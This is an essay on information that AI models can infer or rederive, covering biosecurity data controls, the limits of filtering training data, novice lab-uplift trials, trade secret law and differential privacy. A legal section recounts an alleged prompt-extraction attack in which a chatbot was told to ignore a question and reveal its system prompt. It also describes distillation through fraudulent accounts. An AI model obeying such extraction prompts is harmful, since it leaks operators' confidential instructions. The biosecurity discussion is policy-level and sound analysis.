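Each developer chooses whether to exclude hazardous data, and another developer can train on the same public data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, therefore proposed controls on the data itself, and more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposal to the handling of sensitive health records. The proposal would keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse.

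The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* assigns specific types of data to each level by how much training a model on them is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities. Restrictions tighten as the risk rises. In an interview with Lawfare, two of the scheme's designers discussed how difficult it is to classify data by the capability it supports instead of by the pathogen it describes.

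An analogy with burglary shows why they chose the harder method. A burglar would learn almost nothing about opening a famous bank's vault from a photograph of it, but could learn a general skill from a table of the movements that opened each of ten thousand ordinary locks, even though no single lock in it matters. A list of forbidden targets would restrict the photograph but not the table.

This makes the scheme an effect-based rule, with the usual difficulty that somebody must predict what a dataset will add to a model before anyone has trained on it. What it adds may also change as training methods improve. The scheme can't withdraw data that is already online, so its designers included rules for newly created data.

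Secrecy is more likely to work for new measurements, though, than it was for Google's quantum circuits, because a rival who wants the same data has to repeat the laboratory work. A better language model can help plan that work but can't replace it.

Restrictions could also delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the scheme but asks how it would have worked early in the outbreak. Scientists around the world needed data on a new virus quickly, and any approval process would have taken time. Approving laboratories before an emergency would shorten the wait, but it would favor well-known institutions over others with useful ideas.

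*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the biosecurity organization NTI|bio, recommends giving people access to biological AI tools in tiers based on each tool's risk. Some developers already publish only part of a tool's methods, architecture or data, to limit misuse or to protect its commercial value.

A tool that its developers withhold can itself be rederived. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this and warns that success could undermine safeguards that rely on keeping a tool closed.

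### What models infer from the remaining data

Researchers noticed that early language models sometimes produced accurate information that seemed to be absent from their training data. This can happen even if a filter misses nothing.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out mathematically what a perfect filter achieves. Let H be the harmful samples and W the weights after training. If the filter removes every harmful sample, then

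I(H; W) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Studying the weights would then tell you nothing about which particular samples the developer had removed. But the safe data may still support the harmful task. A student who has never seen an exam paper knows nothing about its particular questions, and may pass anyway after studying the textbook.

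The 2024 experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, in which GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances alone, gives an idea of how far a model can get this way. The researchers used five hidden cities and about 5,000 statements for each, and added random error to the distances. Ten trained copies of the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also picked the right local food 57% of the time when the wrong options came from neighboring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

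Training on the statements worked much better than putting up to 200 of them in a prompt. This suggests that the models inferred the city during training rather than when asked about it. The researchers still thought 2024 models were unlikely to work out hazardous knowledge this way, which would require much more complicated inferences.

Follow-up studies in 2025 found that models could infer facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives another example, in which a model taught 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training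 to make inferences about examples they see later.

These results show that inference during training is common, but most involve a broad theme present in every example. A trait such as being old-fashioned or fond of risk is much easier to infer than a technical procedure with many exact details.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that models have a limited ability to combine two statements without writing out any reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that give the birth years of three people and then say that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. To give the birth year of someone in the second group, a model must find the matching person and then that person's year. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing among the three years, which is right a third of the time. The slight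 advantage of the largest models mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

The two findings are compatible. The city experiment trained a model on thousands of clues to one fact, while the birth-year question gave each clue once. The limit also applies only when a model reasons without writing out its steps. A model that writes them out can find the matching person first and then look up the year, and the systems people use in 2026 routinely work this way. Filtering may therefore keep a model from storing a fact in its weights during training without stopping it from deriving the fact later, when a user asks.

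### Many clues or a missing measurement

Inference should work best when many separate statements point to the same fact. If k statements each give a clue and a filter catches a share c of them, then about

k × (1 − c)

clues remain. A filter that caught 99.9% of the 5,000 distance statements about one city would miss five. On a globe, exact distances to three known places are normally enough to fix a location, so in principle five would do. The random errors would make the answer less certain, and the researchers didn't investigate how few statements GPT-3.5 needed.

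General principles from textbook science appear in thousands of lessons, worked examples and exam answers. If a developer removed all of this material from the training data, the model couldn't help a biology student.

Other facts are out of reach because the remaining data doesn't determine them. *Connecting the Dots* includes a useful case, in which a model sees individual coin flips and must tell whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The typical error in an estimate from n flips is

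√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share of heads. With 122 flips, the error is about 4 percentage points, small enough to choose correctly about 90% of the time. If a filter left only 20 flips, the error would be about 10 points, and even a perfect reasoner would be right only about 70% of the time. More computing power wouldn't help, but more flips would.

Many biological facts can be learned only by observation. For example, general principles aren't enough to work out which of a thousand yeast strains makes bread rise fastest, because the answer depends on details of living cells. A model trained without any reports of the baking trials can only guess.

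The model's guesses may still save work. A baker who tests 1,000 strains in random order will need about 500 tests on average to reach the best one. If a model can correctly narrow the list to 20, the average falls to about 10. The model hasn't inferred which strain is best, but anyone able to run the tests can now find it with about a fiftieth as many. Keeping a measurement out of the training data therefore protects it best when each test is slow or expensive.

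Models trained only on old documents give a rough check on what a model can't infer from its training data. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, as expected, since elections and accidents depend on decisions and chance events that earlier documents don't record.

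The same projects show how hard it is to exclude something completely. A correct answer about a later event may mean that modern text has got into the training data. Talkie's developers used older software to transcribe scanned pages because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that instructions to ignore everything after a certain date don't reliably remove a modern model's later knowledge.

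### Novices in the laboratory

Whether this filtering makes people safer depends on how much a model's knowledge helps someone do real laboratory work. In the largest public trial, which ran from June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

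Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety and how to use a language model. The researchers chose five tasks that together resemble a sensitive kind of virology work. Their main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

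With so few people finishing, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models also got further through the work, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

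People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one came to think it had helped less.

The trial measured the models' uplift against a baseline of internet access. Even a filter that removed every benefit of the models would have changed the results only modestly. However, the models are now about a year and a half old, and they were better at answering questions than at guiding beginners. In METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

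One explanation for the gap is a lack of tacit skill, which also slowed weapons programs. A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly because the right items were among those they requested. In their final attempts, only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

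The hands-on success rate was therefore as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. If better advice had given all 60 people a correct plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could find more uplift. In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a security strategy.

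Smaller laboratory trials don't settle whether AI provides uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the other, with ten, had results that leaned in favor of the group with AI. Both were far too small to detect a moderate effect.

Studies of tasks done on paper or on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure, according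 to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

These figures measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. A fourfold improvement in answering questions can come with a much smaller improvement in the laboratory, where one mistake can ruin a week's work.

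Novices are also the group that filtering is most likely to affect. A trained biologist using a filtered model can find the missing papers and paste them into the prompt, and will notice more of the model's mistakes. The review predicts that well-equipped groups will gain less in relative terms because they start from a higher baseline, but even a modest gain could matter more because they have the specialists and equipment to act on it.

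## Trade secrets and the right to independent discovery

Anyone may buy a competitor's glue, work out in a laboratory how the company makes it, and sell the same thing. Trade secret law penalizes people who steal a secret or break a promise to keep it, but it explicitly permits rederivation. This makes it the clearest example of a holder-based rule. The rule still makes sense when an AI model does the rederiving, though it may protect much less.

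### What the statutes protect

Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it through proper means.

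Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breaking a duty of secrecy. The definition of improper means excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition." Reverse engineering works backwards from the finished product, while independent derivation reaches the same result without using that product.

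The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lists "independent discovery or creation" first among the lawful ways to acquire a trade secret, followed by studying or testing a product on the market. The preamble rules out any exclusive right to the information, though it allows contracts to forbid reverse engineering. The directive also prohibits unauthorized copying of documents from which someone could deduce a secret, so a rival may work out a glue's recipe by testing the glue but not by copying a stolen laboratory notebook.

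### Why the protection is weak

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) explains why lawmakers can accept such weak protection. In 1949, Harshaw Chemical began research on crystals for detecting radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then formed or joined Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within about eight months of its founding.

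Bicron argued that Ohio's trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. A patent gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for a limited time in return for publishing it. If secrecy protected inventions equally well, inventors would have little reason to publish.

The Court saw no conflict, because a patent binds even people who later make the same invention independently, and trade secret law doesn't. Chief Justice Burger compared a patent to a barrier and a trade secret to a sieve. He reasoned that an inventor who could get a patent would rarely rely on secrecy instead, and that the public would lose little if one did, since several people tend to make the same discovery at about the same time. He added that a product on sale shows competitors that a solution exists and may encourage them to look for it, as Google's announcement later did for quantum circuits.

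IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) supports the result but calls the majority's main reasoning flawed. Companies often prefer secrecy to patents. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) argues that secrecy suits many AI inventions better, partly because it is easy to maintain and patent infringement would be hard to detect. If AI makes secrets easier to rederive, this preference should weaken, and inventors may behave more as Burger expected.

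### A two-year formulation in a week

Suppose a company sells a glue that sets under water. Its trade secret is the proportions of a dozen ingredients and the temperature for mixing them. A few years ago, a rival's laboratory would have needed two years of trials to match the glue. Now a rival buys a tube, uses a model to suggest mixtures, tests them on an automated rig, and has the recipe in a week.

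The rival has promised nothing to the glue's maker and received nothing in confidence, so under the statutes it has not misappropriated the secret and may sell its own version. The maker can still use the recipe but has lost the advantage of being the only one who can.

If the rival also keeps the recipe secret, both companies can still protect it from everyone else. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes them as effectively co-owners. The arrangement is weak because either owner may publish the recipe. Someone who derives it but has no glue factory could demand money for staying silent, and Sprankling finds that US states disagree on whether that would be extortion.

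The maker loses much more if a court decides that any glue company could repeat the week's work. The recipe would then be readily ascertainable, and so would no longer be a trade secret. An employee who copied it and sold it to a competitor might have broken a contract, but would not have misappropriated a trade secret. Easy rederivation by strangers can therefore remove the protection against insiders, whom a holder-based rule is meant to bind.

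### Whose tools set the standard

Neither the federal statute nor the model law that most states have adopted defines "readily ascertainable." According to Sprankling, most courts consider how much time, effort and expense it would take to get the information. The courts have no fixed limit like Quist's person-year.

An influential summary of US law adds that a secret isn't readily ascertainable just because someone could in theory piece it together from scattered publications. Sprankling thinks this reflects what people can do unaided, and expects courts to move to a standard based on what AI can do. In one older case, a fireworks company kept protection for a list of likely customers because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. A model might now compile a similar list quickly. The trade secrets lawyer John Marsh told Bloomberg Law that the customer list as a trade secret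 is "on borrowed time" (*AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, 2026).

Courts must also decide whose AI to consider. Another lawyer, Avery Williams, contrasted a man using Claude to code in his basement with a team of scientists using a model they had adapted for the purpose. In Williams's view, it would be hard to call the man's results difficult to obtain. The statutes offer some guidance. Until 2016, the US definition referred to what "the public" could readily ascertain, but it now refers to people who could profit from the information. The European test, as WIPO summarizes it, concerns people "within the circles that normally deal with" such information.

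For the glue, that means asking what an ordinary glue company could do with typical equipment. If only one firm owns a suitable test rig, its week of work is little evidence of how hard the recipe is for others to get. If any firm can rent a rig for a few thousand dollars, the recipe is no longer hard to get. This baseline depends on a definite group of companies, but their tools keep improving, so a recipe can lose its protection without anyone disclosing it.

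Proving what those tools can do will be difficult. An owner who sues must show that others could not readily obtain the information. Sprankling notes that this may require proof that no public model would produce it from a similar prompt. A defendant who already knows the recipe could write a prompt that steers a model towards it. A fairer test would use chemists who had never seen the recipe, much as the Livermore laboratory chose physicists unfamiliar with bomb design. It would also use the models available at the time of the alleged theft, because results from a better model released before the trial would not establish how hard the recipe was to find then.

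IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (April 2026) identified no reported decision on whether information that AI can reconstruct is readily ascertainable. It predicted that courts would treat AI like any other way of searching public sources.

The best-known recent case of reverse engineering would be a poor test of whether AI weakens trade secret protection. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that a YouTuber called LabCoatz produced a "chemically identical" recipe for Coca-Cola after a year's work with borrowed laboratory equipment. The guide attributes the result to the equipment, not to AI, and few people would call a recipe readily ascertainable if finding it took a year with a mass spectrometer.

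### When a lawful method becomes improper

Courts have sometimes ruled against people who found a secret without stealing anything or breaking a promise. In 1970, a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built DuPont factory from an airplane was improper. DuPont could have prevented it only by putting an expensive roof over the site. The law professor Eric Goldman observed in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) that anyone can now look at such a site on Google Earth.

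A more recent case, *Compulife v. Newman*, involved an insurance website that gave free quotes. Competitors hired someone whose software collected more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020, the appeals court reasoned that Compulife had invited people to request as many quotes as humanly possible, so using a bot to take far more "may well be" improper. In 2024, the same court said that automated collection can also be "perfectly legitimate."

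Sprankling argues that *Compulife* should not extend to a model that assembles a secret from many unrelated sources, since the user has not copied a competitor's database. This distinction is sound, and *Compulife* should not extend to the glue company's rival either, because the rival would be testing a product it had bought, however fast its software worked.

*The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, a study by Camilla Hrdy, Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster, gave mock jurors a case modeled on *Compulife*. According to Rutgers, where Hrdy teaches law, the results suggest that jurors are more likely to find a defendant liable, and to award higher damages, when the defendant used AI instead of people. In Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, Pradhan wonders whether the study measured a dislike of automation in general. Hrdy also cautions that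 the finding doesn't mean people will always regard AI use as improper. Still, a rival that used a lawful method could lose in court because the method looks unfair to jurors.

A model's answer may also come from a leak. Suppose one of the glue maker's chemists pastes the recipe into a public chatbot, and the provider trains its next model on the conversation. A rival who later asks that model for a recipe may receive the original and believe the model worked it out. The statute penalizes only people who know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly, so the rival would probably not be liable.

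The maker might no longer have a secret to defend. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a court dismissed a trade secret claim in January 2026 because the plaintiff had developed the material in ChatGPT and so had shared it with a company that owed her no duty of confidentiality.

### Extracting a model's own behavior

AI companies have trade secrets of their own, and users can extract some of them from the companies' products. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of using someone else's medical credentials to get access and tricking the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. In one message, Pathway allegedly asked about a drug's side effects, then told the chatbot to ignore that question and provide the prompt instead.

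Pathway replied that asking questions through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. No court decided the point. OpenEvidence dropped the case after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that OpenEvidence also withdrew its trade secret claims against Doximity, but its breach of contract claims survived a motion to dismiss.

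A third suit accused Veracity-Health of asking a chatbot more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of it. The complaint included no trade secret claim, perhaps because any user can see how a chatbot behaves. The parties settled in late 2025.

Contracts can restrict some of what trade secret law permits, but they bind only the people who accept them. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that terms of use imposed on the general public create a duty of confidentiality, though some courts have treated knowingly breaking such terms as improper. If breaking them were always improper, a company could remove the right to reverse engineer its product by prohibiting it in its terms of use.

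Larger disputes concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's answers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

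Tishler knew of no published decision on whether distillation is misappropriation. Distillation resembles buying a product and studying it, but a developer that offers only answers has deliberately kept the model private. It isn't independent derivation, since every answer comes from the company that holds the secret. The developer's strongest claim is probably about how the distiller gained access to the model's answers. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and opening thousands of accounts under false names fits that description better than asking questions does.

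### Stronger secrecy or patents

Cheap copying can make an invention unprofitable. If a rival starts work on the day the glue goes on sale, the secret is worth roughly

extra profit per year × years until the rival succeeds

If the extra profit is $1 million a year, a two-year lead is worth $2 million and a one-week lead is worth about $19,000. A company would not spend $1 million finding the recipe for a one-week lead, and customers would never get the glue. On this view, the law should give the inventor more protection as copying gets cheaper.

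European lawmakers had a similar worry in 2016. In the directive's preamble, they described industries that rely on secrecy but whose products had become easy to reverse engineer, and asked the European Commission to consider whether those industries need help against "parasitic copying." Chambers warns that companies could otherwise spend too much on guarding information and too little on producing it. The Supreme Court similarly reasoned in *Kewanee* that without legal protection, companies would share secrets with fewer employees, and small firms would struggle to pay for their own security.

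The usual reply is that patents already serve this purpose. A US patent stops even independent inventors for up to 20 years, but its owner has to publish the invention. If trade secret law also bound independent inventors, owners would have the same power without publishing anything and with no fixed end date. Rivals also couldn't check whether they were breaking the law, because the protected information would be secret. The born secret doctrine has the same defect, but it covers a narrow subject with unusually high stakes.

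AI may make patents more useful. One reason to choose secrecy over a patent is that an inventor often can't tell whether a competitor is using a patented process. If AI tools let a rival analyze a company's glue in a week, the company could use the same tools to check the rival's glue for signs of the patented process.

Patents don't cover everything that secrecy does. Customer lists and price data can't be patented, and an invention made by AI without a significant human contribution isn't patentable in the United States. Many existing secrets can no longer be patented either, because an inventor who has used an invention commercially for more than a year generally loses the right to patent it.

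These gaps don't justify a general ban on rederivation. Lawmakers could change the patent rules for inventions that are expensive to find and cheap to copy, and they need not protect a customer list that any competitor could compile in an afternoon. The owner of an old recipe has a harder problem, but may still have advantages that a rival can't get from a model. Chambers expects many people to keep buying Coca-Cola for its name and history, even if another company can make an identical drink.

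## Statistical privacy: defining disclosure when facts can be inferred

Trade secret law can allow inference, but a national statistics office has to guard against it. The office promises people that their answers will stay confidential, then publishes tables from which readers can work out some of those answers. Decades ago, statisticians therefore had to decide which inferences count as a disclosure. Their first definition covers almost any useful publication. Computer scientists later proposed a narrower one, called differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census.

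### Dalenius's definition

A table can reveal facts about people without naming anyone. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) gives the example of a state where 36 people receive a benefit averaging $190 a month. A reader who knows that the program never pays more than $190 can conclude that all 36 receive exactly $190.

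In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure that covers inferred facts. Disclosure occurs if releasing statistics lets someone determine a fact about a person "more accurately than is possible without access" to those statistics. A slightly better guess is enough, and the person need not have taken part in the survey.

Later writers usually present this as an aim, saying that a published database should teach readers nothing about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) identifies that wording as a paraphrase by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. Dalenius doesn't seem to have expected anyone to achieve it. The 1978 report, whose chapter on definitions he helped to write, warns that a requirement of zero risk "would end a large proportion of all releases".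 US confidentiality laws forbade disclosure in absolute terms, and the committee thought a literal reading would stop or drastically reduce the flow of government statistics. In practice, agencies had to keep the risk very low and judge for themselves what to release. Dalenius's definition, like Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, covered far more than anyone wanted to forbid.

### Why useful data cannot meet the aim

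Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) proved that no useful database can meet this aim once readers may have outside knowledge. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) illustrates part of the difficulty with a reader who believes that everyone has two left feet. Any accurate survey of feet will improve this reader's guess about every person in it, and by Dalenius's definition each improvement is a disclosure.

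Dwork (2011) gives a more serious case in a parable about a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary's insurer knows that she smokes and raises her premiums. The study has revealed something about Mary's health, but leaving her out of the data would not have protected her, because the finding would have been the same. She also benefits, because she learns of the risk and joins a program to quit. The only way to keep the insurer from making this inference is to keep everyone from learning that smoking causes cancer.

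Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, imagine that a person's height is sensitive and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody remarks that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but anyone who also has the database can work out her height, even if the database doesn't include her.

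Dwork and Naor's general proof shows how to construct such a remark for any useful database. Suppose the secret is a single digit, 7, and a forthcoming table will contain a digit that nobody can predict, which turns out to be 8. Someone who knows both adds them to get 15 and tells a reader only the last digit, 5. That 5 fits all ten possible secrets equally well until the table is published, after which only 7 fits. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to tables that contain random errors. They admit that this adversary is "arguably contrived". A person who already knows the secret could simply tell it to the reader, whereas Mary's insurer does not need such a person's help.

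The proof also shows why a publisher can't solve the problem by checking what readers know. The publisher would have to anticipate every outside fact that readers might combine with the table, including facts that nobody has published yet. Language models make this even harder because a large stock of outside facts can be applied to every table they process.

### Comparing the data with and without one person

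Differential privacy replaces the absolute aim with a comparison. It limits how much a published result can depend on whether one person's record is in the database:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are databases that differ in one person's record. M is the partly random procedure that turns a database into a published result, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in either order, and for every S. The publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, adding Mary's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate statistics, and at zero the result would not depend on the data.

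Under this definition, the smoking study has not violated Mary's privacy, because her decision to take part made almost no difference to its conclusion.

The randomness is essential because exact counts can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a hospital publishes exact counts of how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and how many patients not named X carry it. Each count covers a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. The usual remedy is to add a random error to each count, with an average size of 1/ε. An error of two or three people hides X's status and barely affects a count in the thousands. Dwork and Roth calculate that if the Census Bureau had used this method in the 2010 census to count the people with each of 10,000 first names, with ε set at 1, there would have been a 95% chance that every count was within about 12 of the true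 number.

### A worked example: randomized response

Social scientists used a method with this property long before anyone defined it. Suppose a survey asks cyclists whether they rode through a red light last week. Each cyclist flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, the cyclist answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the cyclist flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

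A cyclist therefore gives the true answer three-quarters of the time. Someone who ran a red light says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The researchers still learn about cyclists in general. If p is the true share of cyclists who run red lights, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 300 of 1,000 cyclists say "yes", p is about 10%.

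Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that one particular cyclist ran a light, and then sees that the cyclist answered "yes". The chance rises to

(0.01 × 0.75) / (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 2.9%

A "no" would lower the chance to about 0.3%. One answer can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε, which is 3 here. Each further answer with new coin flips can multiply them by 3 again.

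| Suspicion beforehand | After one "yes" | After five separate "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 71% |
| 10% | 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% |

The last column shows an example of a general rule for differential privacy. Dwork and Roth prove that the ε values of separate releases add up, so an agency that publishes many tables from the same data has to divide a fixed total ε among them, or the protection eventually disappears.

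### What the guarantee covers

Better reasoning can't weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. Dwork and Roth show that an analyst can't increase the loss of privacy just by "sitting in a corner and thinking about the output", however much computing power or outside data the analyst has. The random errors limit how much the published result reveals about any one person, and further calculation can't raise that limit. Unlike most of the secrecy rules in earlier sections, this guarantee doesn't depend on how long other people would need to work a fact out, so a publisher need not revise it when a better model appears.

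However, the guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. Suppose the red-light survey finds that 40% of the town's cyclists ran a light. A reader who had put the chance that any given local cyclist did so at 1% may now raise it to 40%, even for a cyclist who refused to take part. For a cyclist who took part and answered "yes", the estimate could rise further, to 67%. The limit of tripling the odds applies only to this second increase.

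*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this a posterior-to-posterior comparison, between what a reader believes after publication and what the reader would have believed if the person's information had first been removed from the data. In information-hazard terms, the baseline includes everything readers could infer from other people's records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) weighs this approach against measuring total risk and against comparing beliefs before and after publication. It recommends that statistical agencies use differential privacy wherever they can implement it effectively, and answers a call for a moratorium by citing working systems such as the 2020 census.

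Deleting a person's record may not remove the evidence about them. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) recounts an argument by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that hiding all evidence of someone's participation requires assumptions about the data and the adversary. If a child gives a cold to the other four people in a household, their records are still evidence about the child. A publisher can protect the household as a group, but the protection weakens as the group grows. With ε at 0.5, one person's record can change the odds by a factor of about 1.6, and five people's records can change them by a factor of about 12.

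### Dangerous whoever supplies it

Differential privacy works for a health study because the publisher can release the general conclusion, which the public ought to have, while keeping individual records secret. A weapons design doesn't allow this separation because the general conclusion is itself the secret.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large library, using differential privacy to protect each document, and a thousand of the documents contain the same restricted design. Removing any one of them would change the model very little, so the guarantee holds. But the model can still learn the design, just as researchers could still learn about smoking from the study. The developer could protect all thousand documents as a group by making ε a thousand times smaller, but the model would then learn hardly anything else that appears in only a thousand documents or fewer.

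The source of a bomb design also matters little to a victim, because a bomb built from a physicist's notes is as destructive as one built from a magazine article or a chatbot's answer. Mary, by contrast, can reasonably ask whether her own participation hurt her. A definition for hazardous facts can still compare two situations, but it would have to compare what people could do in each, regardless of where the information came from.

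### What models infer from ordinary text

Differential privacy also assumes that somebody holds the data and decides what to publish. A person who posts on a public forum has no such intermediary, and adding random errors would spoil the posts. Anyone can read the exact text and draw inferences from it.

Language models infer personal attributes from text well enough that researchers treat this as an established risk. *SPARC* (2026) describes a study by Staab and colleagues that used 520 real Reddit profiles labeled with eight personal attributes. The models could infer such attributes without having memorized the text, the kind of inference Weidinger and colleagues had warned about.

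The models don't have to be large to make these inferences. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested open-weight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. For example, the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used even simpler tools. They trained basic statistical classifiers on Reddit comments and could often predict gender, country of origin or personality type better than a naive guess. Developers train language models not to infer legally protected characteristics, but that training doesn't stop someone from using a basic classifier instead.

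Detailed facts are harder to infer than broad ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave models 50 tweets from each user and had them predict the user's occupation and interests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek predicted broad occupational groups about equally well, and both did worse on narrower ones.

Models can also be confidently wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on writing that went against the usual link between age and style, and found that they made wrong attributions and that their confidence was unreliable. Formal writing often comes from older people, so a model that relies on this pattern will be right about many writers but wrong about a teenager who writes formally. A wrong inference can still do harm, as with the employer who guesses an applicant's religion. If a man almost stops buying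 bread and an analyst concludes that he has diabetes, Dwork and Roth consider him harmed whether or not he has it.

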